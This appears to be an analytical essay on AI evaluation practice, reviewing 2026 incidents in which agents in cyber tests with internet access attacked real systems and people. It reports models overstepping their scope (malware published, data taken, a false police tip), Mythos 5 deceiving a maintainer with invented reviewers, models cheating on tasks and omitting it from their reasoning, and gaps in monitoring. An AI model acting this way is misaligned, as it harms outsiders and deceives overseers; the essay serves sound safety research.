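AISI thinks the difficulty of the task and a mistake in AISI's own prompt made this worse. In a number of runs, the faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the range without going beyond the intended scope. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the range as intended.

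The evaluators also had no monitoring designed to watch the runs as they happened, so the alert came from the general security system, after the fact. They had not told the agents what they could and couldn't do online, although OpenAI says the prompt identified the networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of scope. The agents therefore had no rules about how to treat everyone else on the internet. AISI said it had not previously seen a clear need for such rules with models that had gone through alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend.

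### An old judgement about internet access

AISI had judged the risk of an open internet connection acceptable for earlier generations of models, given the realism it added. It now concedes that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

This mistake is easy to make because the risk grew without anybody doing anything unusual. The evaluators opened the same kind of connection as before but gave it to a more capable model, which changes the configuration of a test even if every other setting stays the same. An older agent might have used the connection to download tools and little else, but Mythos 5 could also invent people and impersonate them.

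In one respect, a default like this is worse than access granted out of curiosity. An evaluator who opens a connection on a hunch has to decide to do so, and a colleague may ask her why, whereas nobody had to justify internet access for the July runs. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The cyber ranges were the exception, even though agents in those tests were instructed to break into systems.

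The connection was also much wider than downloading tools required, since the agents could use it to open accounts, send messages and upload files.

Three years earlier, in 2023, METR's predecessor ARC Evals tested whether language-model agents could carry out realistic tasks on their own. Experimenters sometimes let an agent take several steps without approving each one during routine or low-risk work, but when an agent browsed the web, a human supervisor approved every action individually. Experimenters were to stop a run if the agent was about to interact with a person who hadn't consented, or to do anything unethical or illegal. For a task on targeted phishing, the experimenter simulated the victim's replies.

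These rules covered only one set of experiments. OpenAI had described a separate test in which a model dealt with a person on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do small jobs. The person did not know about the experiment, and ARC Evals noted that different guidelines applied to the test.

ARC Evals also considered whether an agent might take a harmful action without its supervisor noticing. It judged the agents of 2023 too weak to do so, but added that this could change as models improved. AISI's judgement about internet access needed the same caveat.

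Having a person approve every step would be slow and expensive when an agent works through the night, and AISI had 122 runs to complete. A tired supervisor might also have approved the malicious code, which the agent presented as a repair. But applying the stop condition about people who hadn't consented takes much less expertise than reviewing code, and a supervisor who followed it would have ended the worst run when the agent first approached the maintainer.

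### Was the outcome foreseeable?

The software developer Simon Willison read the technical report the day after AISI released it. He was most surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. Once he knew that, and that the classifiers were off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising".

AISI also had a recent warning. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI models. AISI's evaluation began four days later in an environment that was not isolated.

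Inside AI Policy's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* quotes the security technologist Bruce Schneier approving of the lessons AISI drew and calling it a good group. He thought the agents had clearly gone beyond their assignment, but without breaking any explicit prohibition. He compared them to a genie that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't intend. He thought a better prompt might have avoided this particular deception, but that nobody can write prompts that rule out every such misreading. He was much harder on the companies than on AISI. He also considered it stupid not to test what models can do, because attackers will find out anyway.

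Willison and Schneier disagree less than their tone suggests. Willison was criticizing the network settings, while Schneier was mostly defending the testing and AISI's response. On the network settings, Willison has the stronger argument. AISI says in its defence that it had not anticipated behaviour of this extent and severity, and had never before seen an agent aim social engineering at real people. That is plausible, since few people would have predicted that an agent would invent reviewers for its own malware. But even without predicting that, AISI could have foreseen that an agent would eventually attack the wrong target, because it had told agents to break into computers, removed their filters and connected them to the internet.

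### Would a clearer instruction have helped?

AISI's technical report suggested that clearer instructions might have prevented the behaviour. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea at AISI, using a simulated internet. In very long runs, the software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from there.

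The researchers first added information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the internet was real. Even with 16 such additions, Mythos 5 went on to attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A plain prohibition worked far better than evidence that a real person would be harmed, and it might work better still in the original prompt, where evaluators would normally put it. Even so, 3 in 25 is a high failure rate if an instruction is a stranger's only protection.

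The team also asked the models directly about the attack. When given enough of the added information, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would cause harm. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's answers to find out whether it will respect the limits on a new connection.

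### Connections that nobody meant to open

OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents across six runs.

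All three involved capture-the-flag exercises in an environment belonging to Irregular, the security company that also studied larger budgets on cyber tasks. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment was connected. The prompts did not limit where the models could look for the flag, presumably because a closed network would have done so by itself.

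In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January 2026, also in an environment built by Irregular. The first review had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then extended its search far beyond its cyber tests, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts, and found nothing else as severe.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
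|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this in depth |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, took user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then got into a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
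| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Took the internet for a replica, later concluded that it was real, and stopped |

In AISI's case, security staff found the activity within about three days. Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for much longer, around seven months for the January one. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything either. One likely reason for the delay is that people don't watch for internet traffic from an environment they believe is sealed. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped it find the problem sooner.

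On the day AISI reported its incident, OpenAI disclosed a very similar case from Irregular's tests. OpenAI's models had also been told they had no internet access. A fictional target's name happened to match a real web domain, and a model broke into the real site and operated it with credentials it had found. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats Anthropic's four cases as a problem with evaluation suppliers rather than as four separate model failures. It also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test.

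Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes its own incidents, which it attributes to a misconfiguration, from AISI's, where the evaluators had granted access deliberately. That distinction may be less clear than it suggests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* cites an unnamed source who said that the Irregular environments had internet access to make the tests realistic, and that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, only one side intended the connection. Anthropic says neither company knew about the misconfiguration, and one anonymous source doesn't outweigh that. But Anthropic also blames a misunderstanding with its partner, which would fit two companies with different expectations about the network.

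When several organisations are involved in an evaluation, access counts as "planned" only if all of them knew the plan. The people who write the model's instructions need to know what the network's operators have connected the model to.

### Anthropic's second explanation

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the set-up. It had told the models there was no internet, so they mistook the real systems they found for parts of the simulation. Anthropic thought the mistake was arguably reasonable and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure.

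In September it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. Its new explanation was a combination of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm in order to finish a task.

The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Anthropic altered the evidence in the original transcript and restarted the model from various points in it. When the changes made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the run, without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the run.

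Opus 4.7, by contrast, had accepted that its target was real and had hardly ever questioned whether it was allowed to attack it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. A clear statement of scope might have prevented much of the harm in that incident, though it would probably have restrained Mythos 5 less.

In July, Anthropic expressed "cautious optimism" because the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. But when Anthropic later reran parts of the transcript, the model kept attacking in most of the new versions, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

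Anthropic then built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true, so it is hard to know how they would behave on the real internet.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic's models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the OpenAI model attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. AISI ran that test entirely in simulation, which shows that evaluators can study this kind of behaviour without a live connection. But simulations can give unreliable results when a model is too aware of being in one, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their experiment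 with the edited summaries.

If the July explanation were right, evaluators could have prevented the attacks by telling the models the truth about the network, but under the September explanation, Mythos 5 might well have attacked anyway. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, so its change of mind makes the network settings more important.

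Most of this evidence comes from the organisations whose tests went wrong. METR is supposed to provide an independent view, and Anthropic has signed an agreement giving it access for an initial eight weeks to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. AISI is also sharing its transcripts. METR does not appear to have published findings on either organisation's incidents yet, but it has reported on the Hugging Face incident after spending six unpaid days at OpenAI's offices. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that 7% of the transcripts it examined there were spoofed. Nobody has reported similar spoofing at AISI or Anthropic, but both rely heavily on transcripts to work out what their models did, so METR's finding is a reason to want an outside check.

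### A gap in a list of prohibitions

The models in these incidents were all doing security exercises, but in October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a case in which the task had nothing to do with hacking. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia that had a form for sending tips to the police. It filled in the form and wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description nearby, although the page contained no description.

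The model had live access to the web. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions barred it from buying anything on the sites it visited, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal details, and making destructive submissions. Anthropic acknowledged that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms.

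The items on the list are sensible, and most of them concern money, accounts and damage to websites. Whoever wrote it apparently didn't consider that text entered in a harmless-looking box could reach a detective. A list of prohibitions allows anything its writer failed to imagine, which a list of permitted actions would block. If the evaluators had allowed the model only to read pages and follow links, the tip would have been against the rules without anyone having to foresee it. But this safer rule would also have excluded many of the everyday tasks that Anthropic presumably wanted to see.

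The tip did little damage, because the police website marked it as spam and nobody investigated it. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks after it was submitted. Anthropic disclosed a second case at the same time, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. It attributed most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", its name for a model's habit of working around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip doesn't fit that description well, because no restriction was blocking the model.

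### Curiosity-driven grants in the public record

AISI's agents and Haiku 4.5 had standing permission to use the internet from the start. In the Irregular cases, the models had a connection that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't know about. In the Hugging Face case, the models got internet access on their own. None of these disclosures describes an evaluator who saw something interesting in a transcript and widened the model's access to find out what it would do next. The public record therefore covers standing permissions and misconfigurations in some detail, but includes almost nothing about access granted out of curiosity.

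The closest example to granting access mid-study is the method ARC Evals used in 2023, in which a supervisor decided during the run whether each action on the web could go ahead. She could let the agent continue or stop it, but she was applying rules ARC Evals had set beforehand, and curiosity about what the agent would do next wasn't supposed to affect her decisions.

Curiosity-driven grants may be more common than the 2026 disclosures suggest. Organisations disclosed those incidents because models had affected outsiders or tried to. An evaluator who opens a connection for an afternoon has nothing to report if nothing goes wrong, and the reviews that followed the incidents would probably have missed her too. Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then for harmful behaviour, but not for changes that evaluators had made to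 the settings.

People outside these organisations can't easily fill the gap. AISI has released some of its prompts, and Anthropic has published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Readers can see from a transcript what a model reached in one run, but they would also need the settings of that run and the previous one, as well as the original study plan, to tell whether someone had widened the model's access between the two.

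## How does a new affordance change the risk that was accepted at the start?

When the evaluator in the running example began her study, she or somebody above her presumably decided that it was safe enough to run. The model might turn out to be very good at breaking into computers, but it could do little harm to outsiders from a sandbox with no internet connection. If she opens a connection on the third day, the model is the same as before, but the main reason for thinking the study safe no longer holds, and nobody has yet decided whether it is safe with the connection open.

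A safety judgement is a claim that harm is unlikely enough or small enough to accept under certain conditions, so it applies only to the model in the configuration that was assessed. Granting a new affordance changes one of those conditions. Many grants don't affect the judgement. For example, a calculator in a sealed sandbox makes no difference, because the case for safety never depended on the model being bad at arithmetic. But an internet connection would invalidate an argument that the model couldn't reach anyone. Before making a grant, the evaluator can check whether each step of the original argument still holds with the new affordance.

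A larger token budget is a less obvious risk, but it can matter a great deal once the model has a connection. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent in AISI's worst run kept attacking until it reached its token limit. The limit stopped the attack, though presumably nobody had set it for that purpose. In a simulated continuation of the same run, Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 about its victim after each step. The further it got, the more often it answered that the victim was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. An evaluator who extends such a run may be giving the model more tokens when its judgement is worst.

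### How affordances combine

Suppose the missing tool is on a code-hosting site. The evaluator could open an internet connection, give the model the password to her laboratory's account on the site, or do both.

| What the model has | Can it get the tool? | What it can do to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | Nothing, as long as the sandbox holds |
| Password alone | No | Nothing, as long as the sandbox holds |
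| Connection alone | Yes, if the tool is public | Attack exposed systems, and open accounts on sites that let it |
| Both | Yes | All of that, and also publish code and write to people from an established account |

The password is harmless by itself because it does nothing without a connection. Once there is a connection, the password removes an obstacle that might have stopped the model. The two together are therefore riskier than the connection alone, and she would miss this if she assessed each separately and added the results.

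Some evidence for this comes from a larger test by Järviniemi and colleagues. They built 100 simulated security challenges, each starting from a summary of earlier failed attempts, and measured how often models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the challenge. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical barriers in its written reasoning, rather than harm or scope. In one run, it found that the network blocked outgoing email and that a captcha, a puzzle to keep out automated visitors, stopped it from opening a GitHub account. An evaluator who gave the model a working account at that point, even for an innocent reason, would have removed one of those barriers.

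Seven kinds of grant can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, counting the case with no grants, and an evaluator who tests each kind alone covers only seven of them. Stix and colleagues advise considering every action that an affordance could enable, along with its bad consequences. Nobody can do that completely, but most harm to outsiders requires a network connection, so the evaluator can start with the combinations that include network access.

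She also has to allow for affordances that the model finds on its own. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used the access token it had found online to check whether a system inside the range was contacting GitHub or another update service. Anyone who had assessed only the third row of the table would have misjudged that run.

### What a clean record can rule out

An evaluator who wants to open a connection may point out that the model has completed 100 runs without an incident. The first step in judging how reassuring that is takes only simple arithmetic.

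Suppose every run has the same probability p of causing an incident, and the runs don't affect one another. The chance of no incidents in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

If n runs produce no incidents, the 95% upper bound p on the true incident rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small.

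After 100 clean runs, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3%. At that rate, another 1,000 runs would produce about 30 incidents. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but 100 runs aren't enough to establish that. To lower the bound to 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 clean runs, which is more than most studies of long tasks can complete.

This assumes that an incident could have happened in each of those runs. If a harm requires an internet connection, it cannot happen in a properly sealed run, even if the model would attack strangers in 20% of connected runs. The 100 clean runs therefore cannot show whether that rate is 20% or 0%. In the rule, n should count only the runs in which the harm was possible. Here that number is zero, so the rule gives no bound.

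Sealed runs can still provide warnings. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the eight other Mythos 5 runs Anthropic examined, the model repeatedly guessed at the evaluation computer's password. It could have done that without the internet, and an evaluator who saw this behavior in a sandbox would have a good reason to keep the sandbox closed. Not seeing it would be much weaker evidence for opening the sandbox, because a model that can't reach outsiders has little reason to plan an attack on them.

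A clean record from connected runs may depend on something that the grant removes. In the simulated challenges, GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 500 runs, and Opus 5.5 never did in 300. The rule of three puts the upper bounds on the rates at 0.6% and 1%, or somewhat higher if repeats of the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. But Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical barriers for not going through with an attack, whereas Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or out of scope. If a grant removes those barriers, GPT-5.5's 500 clean runs are weak evidence of what it will do next. Opus 5.5's record seems more likely to hold, although the newer Anthropic models often suspected that their alignment was being tested, and they might be less careful when they didn't. The stated reasons are only a rough guide, since many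 transcripts contained a mixture.

### Rates from the July 2026 runs

AISI's incident is a rare case where an evaluator can calculate a rate for models with live internet access. The rates below use run counts published by AISI and Anthropic.

| Model | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
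| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |

These are Wilson intervals, which work better than the textbook formula when there are few events. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the textbook formula would put the lower end below zero.

The overall rate of 8.2% is an average over a particular mixture of models, so it isn't much use to somebody planning a study of one of them. A rate of 1 in 35 may sound like an isolated mishap, but over 50 runs the chance of at least one incident is

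1 − (34/35)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.77, or about 77%.

An incident becomes more likely than not after 24 runs, but this estimate is very uncertain because there is so little data. Over 50 runs, the chance of an incident is about 22% if the true rate is at the bottom of the interval, and an incident is almost certain if the rate is at the top. At Mythos 5's estimated rate, the chance of an incident reaches 90% within ten runs.

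The five other models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs, which puts the upper bound on their pooled rate at about 7%. But each model averaged fewer than nine runs, and nine clean runs can't rule out a rate of 28%. So the data don't show that any particular one of the five is safer than Mythos 5, though they may well be.

All these calculations treat the runs as independent, but they weren't. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* describes an agent that wrote rules of engagement for other agents in a shared repository. The agent told them how to avoid exhausting their shared limit on requests and asked them to post any solutions they found. When one run can make the next more likely to go wrong, the intervals understate the uncertainty. GPT-5.6 Sol's one bad run relied partly on a token from another agent, so the model might have behaved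 better if AISI had tested it alone.

The runs weren't representative either. They covered two cyber ranges, with safety filters off and faulty instructions in some runs, and AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The simulated challenges suggest how much the rate can change. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in 7% of them, which is well within its confidence interval. Mythos 5 did so in 60%, far above the top of its own interval, even though the simulation counted only that final stage of an attack and AISI's figure includes any unsanctioned action. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among runs in one configuration, and granting a new affordance changes the configuration.

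An evaluator who is about to connect a model that is stuck on its task to the internet should estimate the risk from the runs most like that one, even if there are only a few dozen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first search that found incidents in six of roughly 141,000 runs, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in 12 at AISI. But many of the 141,000 runs may have given the model no reason to go online, so the lower rate may understate the risk.

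### What disconnecting the model leaves behind

An evaluator might compromise by opening the connection for ten minutes, watching closely, and closing it if anything looks wrong. She could then restart the model from the same state as before, but that wouldn't undo anything the model had changed outside the sandbox while the connection was open.

In AISI's worst run, the agent emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and made five file transfers, according to a technical report diagram reproduced in Willison (2026). Closing the connection afterwards could not undo any of this. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted the other people affected. Somebody had already run the malicious code by then.

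Some of what a model leaves behind can keep doing harm after its run ends. One agent posted a fake bot message for the next AI agent to read, saying that its code change had been approved and was waiting to be merged. Later runs could also use the accounts and credentials that agents had left in public. An evaluator can cancel a password she gave a model, but that won't close any accounts the model opened with it.

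She can't count on the model to stop by itself either. According to XenoSpectrum's summary of the evidence, models attacked less when they recognised the harm early, but almost never stopped once an attack had begun. Access that looks harmless at first may become harmful later in the evaluation.

An evaluator who waits until tomorrow to open a connection loses only a day, but if she opens it today and the model emails a stranger, she can't undo that. She should therefore demand a stronger argument for opening a connection than for increasing the budget in a sealed sandbox, even when she thinks both are probably safe. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models in them behave as expected.

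### Impossible tasks and frustrated models

A model that can't solve its task legitimately has more reason to try something else. AISI thinks there is good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more "transgressive" solutions, and its own study contained some by accident. In the faulty runs, XenoSpectrum explains, the instructions put off limits a network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this fault. (These are not the same ten runs as the ones with unsanctioned actions on the internet.)

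It's hard to judge a model that does this, because it broke an explicit rule but attacked the network the designers had meant it to attack. A model that obeyed the rule would have had no intended route left, so it would have had to give up or look for a route elsewhere. We also can't use the 7 in 10 figure to work out how much the fault multiplied the risk, because the same route isn't forbidden in a run with correct instructions.

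Extra access is most dangerous when a model has tried everything on an impossible task and is still stuck, which is also when an evaluator is most tempted to help by granting it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 20 of 100 runs are impossible because of a set-up mistake, and that a model with an internet connection would attack outsiders in 25% of the impossible runs and 5% of the others. If the evaluator connected all 100 runs, she could expect nine incidents, a rate of 9%. But she connects only the runs that look stuck, which include all 20 impossible ones and 20 that are merely hard. She can expect six incidents in those 40 runs, a rate of 15%. The better she gets at picking out the impossible runs, the closer the rate comes to 25%. A risk estimate based on average runs would therefore be too low for the runs she connects.

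Giving a model new access during an evaluation may also act as a hint about how to solve the task. Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer in AISI's incident was a real person. In about a third of the answers they classified, the models argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the only path they had found must be the intended one. In about a quarter, they argued that the other routes looked blocked. Both arguments are circular, because they assume that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. A model that reasons this way and receives an internet connection after days of failure could easily conclude that the evaluators want it to find the solution online. Even if they only meant to let it download a tool, it might take the connection as permission to attack whatever it finds there.

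A hard task and an impossible one can look much the same in a transcript, because the model fails repeatedly at both. In AISI's faulty runs, correcting the instructions would have opened the intended route without any change to the network. The evaluator with the missing tool should also check whether her range can be solved as designed before she treats the model's repeated failures as a reason to add network access.

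### When the model asks for more

Sometimes the model itself asks for more access. It might report that it needs a package from the internet, ask for a password, or ask whether it may contact the owner of a system. The last request is for a permission, not an affordance, and it's particularly easy to approve because nobody has to change a setting. Stix and colleagues' worry about manipulation by future systems applies to both kinds of request.

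Mythos 5 tried to win the maintainer's approval by deception. According to the summary of its reasoning that Willison reproduces, it delayed a comment from a reviewer it had invented so that the feedback would look independent. The maintainer was an outsider, and AISI says that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. Nothing in the incidents of 2026 shows a model persuading its evaluators to give it a connection, but a model that deceives a maintainer to win approval might one day try something similar on an evaluator.

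A request by itself is weak evidence of bad intent. Suppose one model in ten would misuse a connection. Those models request a connection in 80% of the runs where they get stuck, and the others do so in 50%. After a request, the chance that the model would misuse the connection rises from 10% to only about 15% (0.08/0.53). Evaluators would also much rather have the model ask than look for a way around the sandbox, and they can refuse without treating the request as misconduct.

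The greater danger is that the evaluator relies on the model's reasons. Even if she knows a lot about AI, she may know little about what happened overnight except what the model wrote. Its reasons can be wrong even if it doesn't intend to manipulate her. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. A model with the same bias could argue fluently that the connection is safe and that the task needs it. The evaluator should check those claims against something the model didn't write, such as the network settings or the range's design.

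Refusing explicit requests doesn't remove the model's influence either. In the running example, failed downloads were enough to give the evaluator the idea of connecting the model to the internet. A capable model could in principle cause such failures deliberately to get access. There is no evidence that any model has done so, and a missing tool is a far more likely explanation, but she might not be able to tell which it was from the transcript alone.

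## What does a change of conditions do to the meaning of the result?

Suppose the evaluator copies the missing tool into the sandbox and the model finishes the range on its next run. She could report that the model can finish the range, report a success rate, or report, based on the earlier runs, that the model can't finish it. Her change of conditions weakens some of these claims much more than others.

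### One success, a rate, or a failure

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do a task, no matter how many failures came first or whether the evaluator supplied a tool on a hunch. But the claim has to include the conditions under which the model succeeded. If the evaluator gave it a tool and a password, she has shown what it can do with both, and she would have to take one away to find out whether it needed both.

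"The model does this 30% of the time" describes the model in a particular configuration. If the model succeeded in three of ten runs but had a tool in only six of them, the 30% doesn't estimate its success rate with the tool or without it. Unless the evaluator reports which runs had the tool, readers can't separate the two groups, and the 30% has no clear meaning.

Failures never prove that a model cannot do a task, and an unreported change of conditions can make them even weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a run has a budget of 100 million tokens and an evaluator supplies a tool after 90 million. On a range as long as The Last Ones, the remaining 10 million may well be too few. Reporting that the model failed even with the tool would then be true but quite misleading.

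Granting extra access changes the meaning of a success rate least when the grant is planned. If the evaluator plans in advance to give the model a tool after three failures, she can treat the whole procedure as one configuration, repeat it, and report how often the model succeeds under it. She can't do this if she grants access out of curiosity, because nobody knows what she would have granted if the transcript had looked different. If the model gets access by accident, the runs measure its performance under the conditions it had, even if the study plan specified others.

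### When is a success genuine?

A model can appear to complete a difficult task by exploiting a flaw in the task or its surroundings. AISI calls such out-of-scope actions cheating, and every model it has checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried it. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. They didn't reliably admit it when asked, and they often left it out of their written reasoning. To know whether a success was genuine, an evaluator therefore has to check the model's actions as well as its explanations.

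Each new kind of access may also give a model a new shortcut. This happened on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find obscure facts online. Web access was planned because the test requires it, but some of the answers had leaked onto the web. Anthropic reported in a 6 March 2026 correction to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 that a better detector had flagged 11 unintended solutions by several agents working together. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got 8 of the 11 right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

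So a tainted success doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, either. If Anthropic had marked all 11 answers wrong, the score would have fallen by about 0.9 points, but the reruns lowered it by only 0.24. For its best single-agent result, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without a rerun, so that score may now be slightly too low. Such differences hardly matter on a benchmark with more than a thousand questions, but on a cyber range with ten runs, one false success changes the result by ten points.

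*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. But a network misconfiguration had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that they could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines on the outside.

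The successes still show that two models, given only an objective, could take control of the most protected part of a hardened network from that starting position. They don't show that the models could have done it from the intended starting position. The models may well be able to, but AISI would need a corrected range and fresh runs to find out. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per success, another 12 would cost about $2,000.

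The same error was probably present in GPT-5.6 Sol's runs. If so, that model's failures are more informative, because it failed even with a head start.

A model that solves the range in every run could still have a true success rate well below 100%. At a true rate of 78%, it would solve the range 12 times in a row about one time in twenty (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out unfinished runs. This is reasonable if a technical fault ended them, but it would overstate the success rate if runs tended to end early when they were going badly.

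### How trying again inflates a result

Statisticians speak of optional stopping when a researcher looks at the results so far before deciding whether to collect more. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of its runs, and an evaluator keeps running it until it succeeds once. She then divides successes by runs, so she reports 100% if the first run works, 50% if the second does, and so on. Over many such studies, her reported rate would average

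0.1 × ln(1/0.1) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.26,

or 26%, more than twice the true rate. Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. Escalation makes it particularly likely, because the natural moment to stop granting things is when the model finally succeeds.

Now suppose she makes five grants, none of which really helps. After each one she compares the model's success rate with the earlier rate and accepts an improvement that chance alone would produce only 5% of the time. If the five comparisons are independent, the chance that at least one useless grant appears to help is

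1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226, or 22.6%.

The figure is somewhat lower if she compares all five with the same earlier runs, but still well above the 5% she thought she was accepting.

Selective reporting can do as much damage without any formal test. Suppose five configurations each have a true success rate of 30% and get ten runs each. Let F(k) be the chance that one configuration gets at most k successes, so the chance that all five do is F(k)⁵. Summing 1 − F(k)⁵ for k from 0 to 9 gives an expected 4.7 successes for the highest-scoring configuration. It will therefore show a success rate of about 47% on average, and a similar calculation gives about 14% for the lowest-scoring one.

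| What the evaluator reports | Average reported rate |
|---|---|
| The best of the five | 47% |
| All five together | 30% |
| The worst of the five | 14% |

An evaluator who wants a striking demonstration can report 47%, and a developer who wants its model to look harmless can report 14%. Both numbers come from real runs. A useful tool will raise the true rate, so the configuration with the highest score is often better than the others, but its score tends to overstate the difference.

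Results from language models can vary widely with how an experiment is run and analysed. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) ran 2,430 versions of one experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. The versions differed in model family, instructions, question and treatment of outliers, among other things. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

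Vaccaro thinks experiments with AI agents are unusually prone to this problem because researchers have many defensible choices and another attempt takes only seconds and costs pennies. Attempts on cyber ranges take longer; successful GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy, for example, took a median of 15.4 hours. That discourages researchers from casually searching for a better result, but it also keeps the number of runs small, so a lucky streak distorts the result more.

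### Exploring first, then freezing the configuration

The simplest remedy is to divide the study into two phases and disclose this in the report. In the exploratory phase, the evaluator can try anything she has judged safe, planned or not. Then she picks a configuration, fixes every part of it, decides how many new runs to do, and reports the success rate from those runs alone. In the example with five equal configurations, the one that scored best in exploration would average 47% there and 30% in the new runs.

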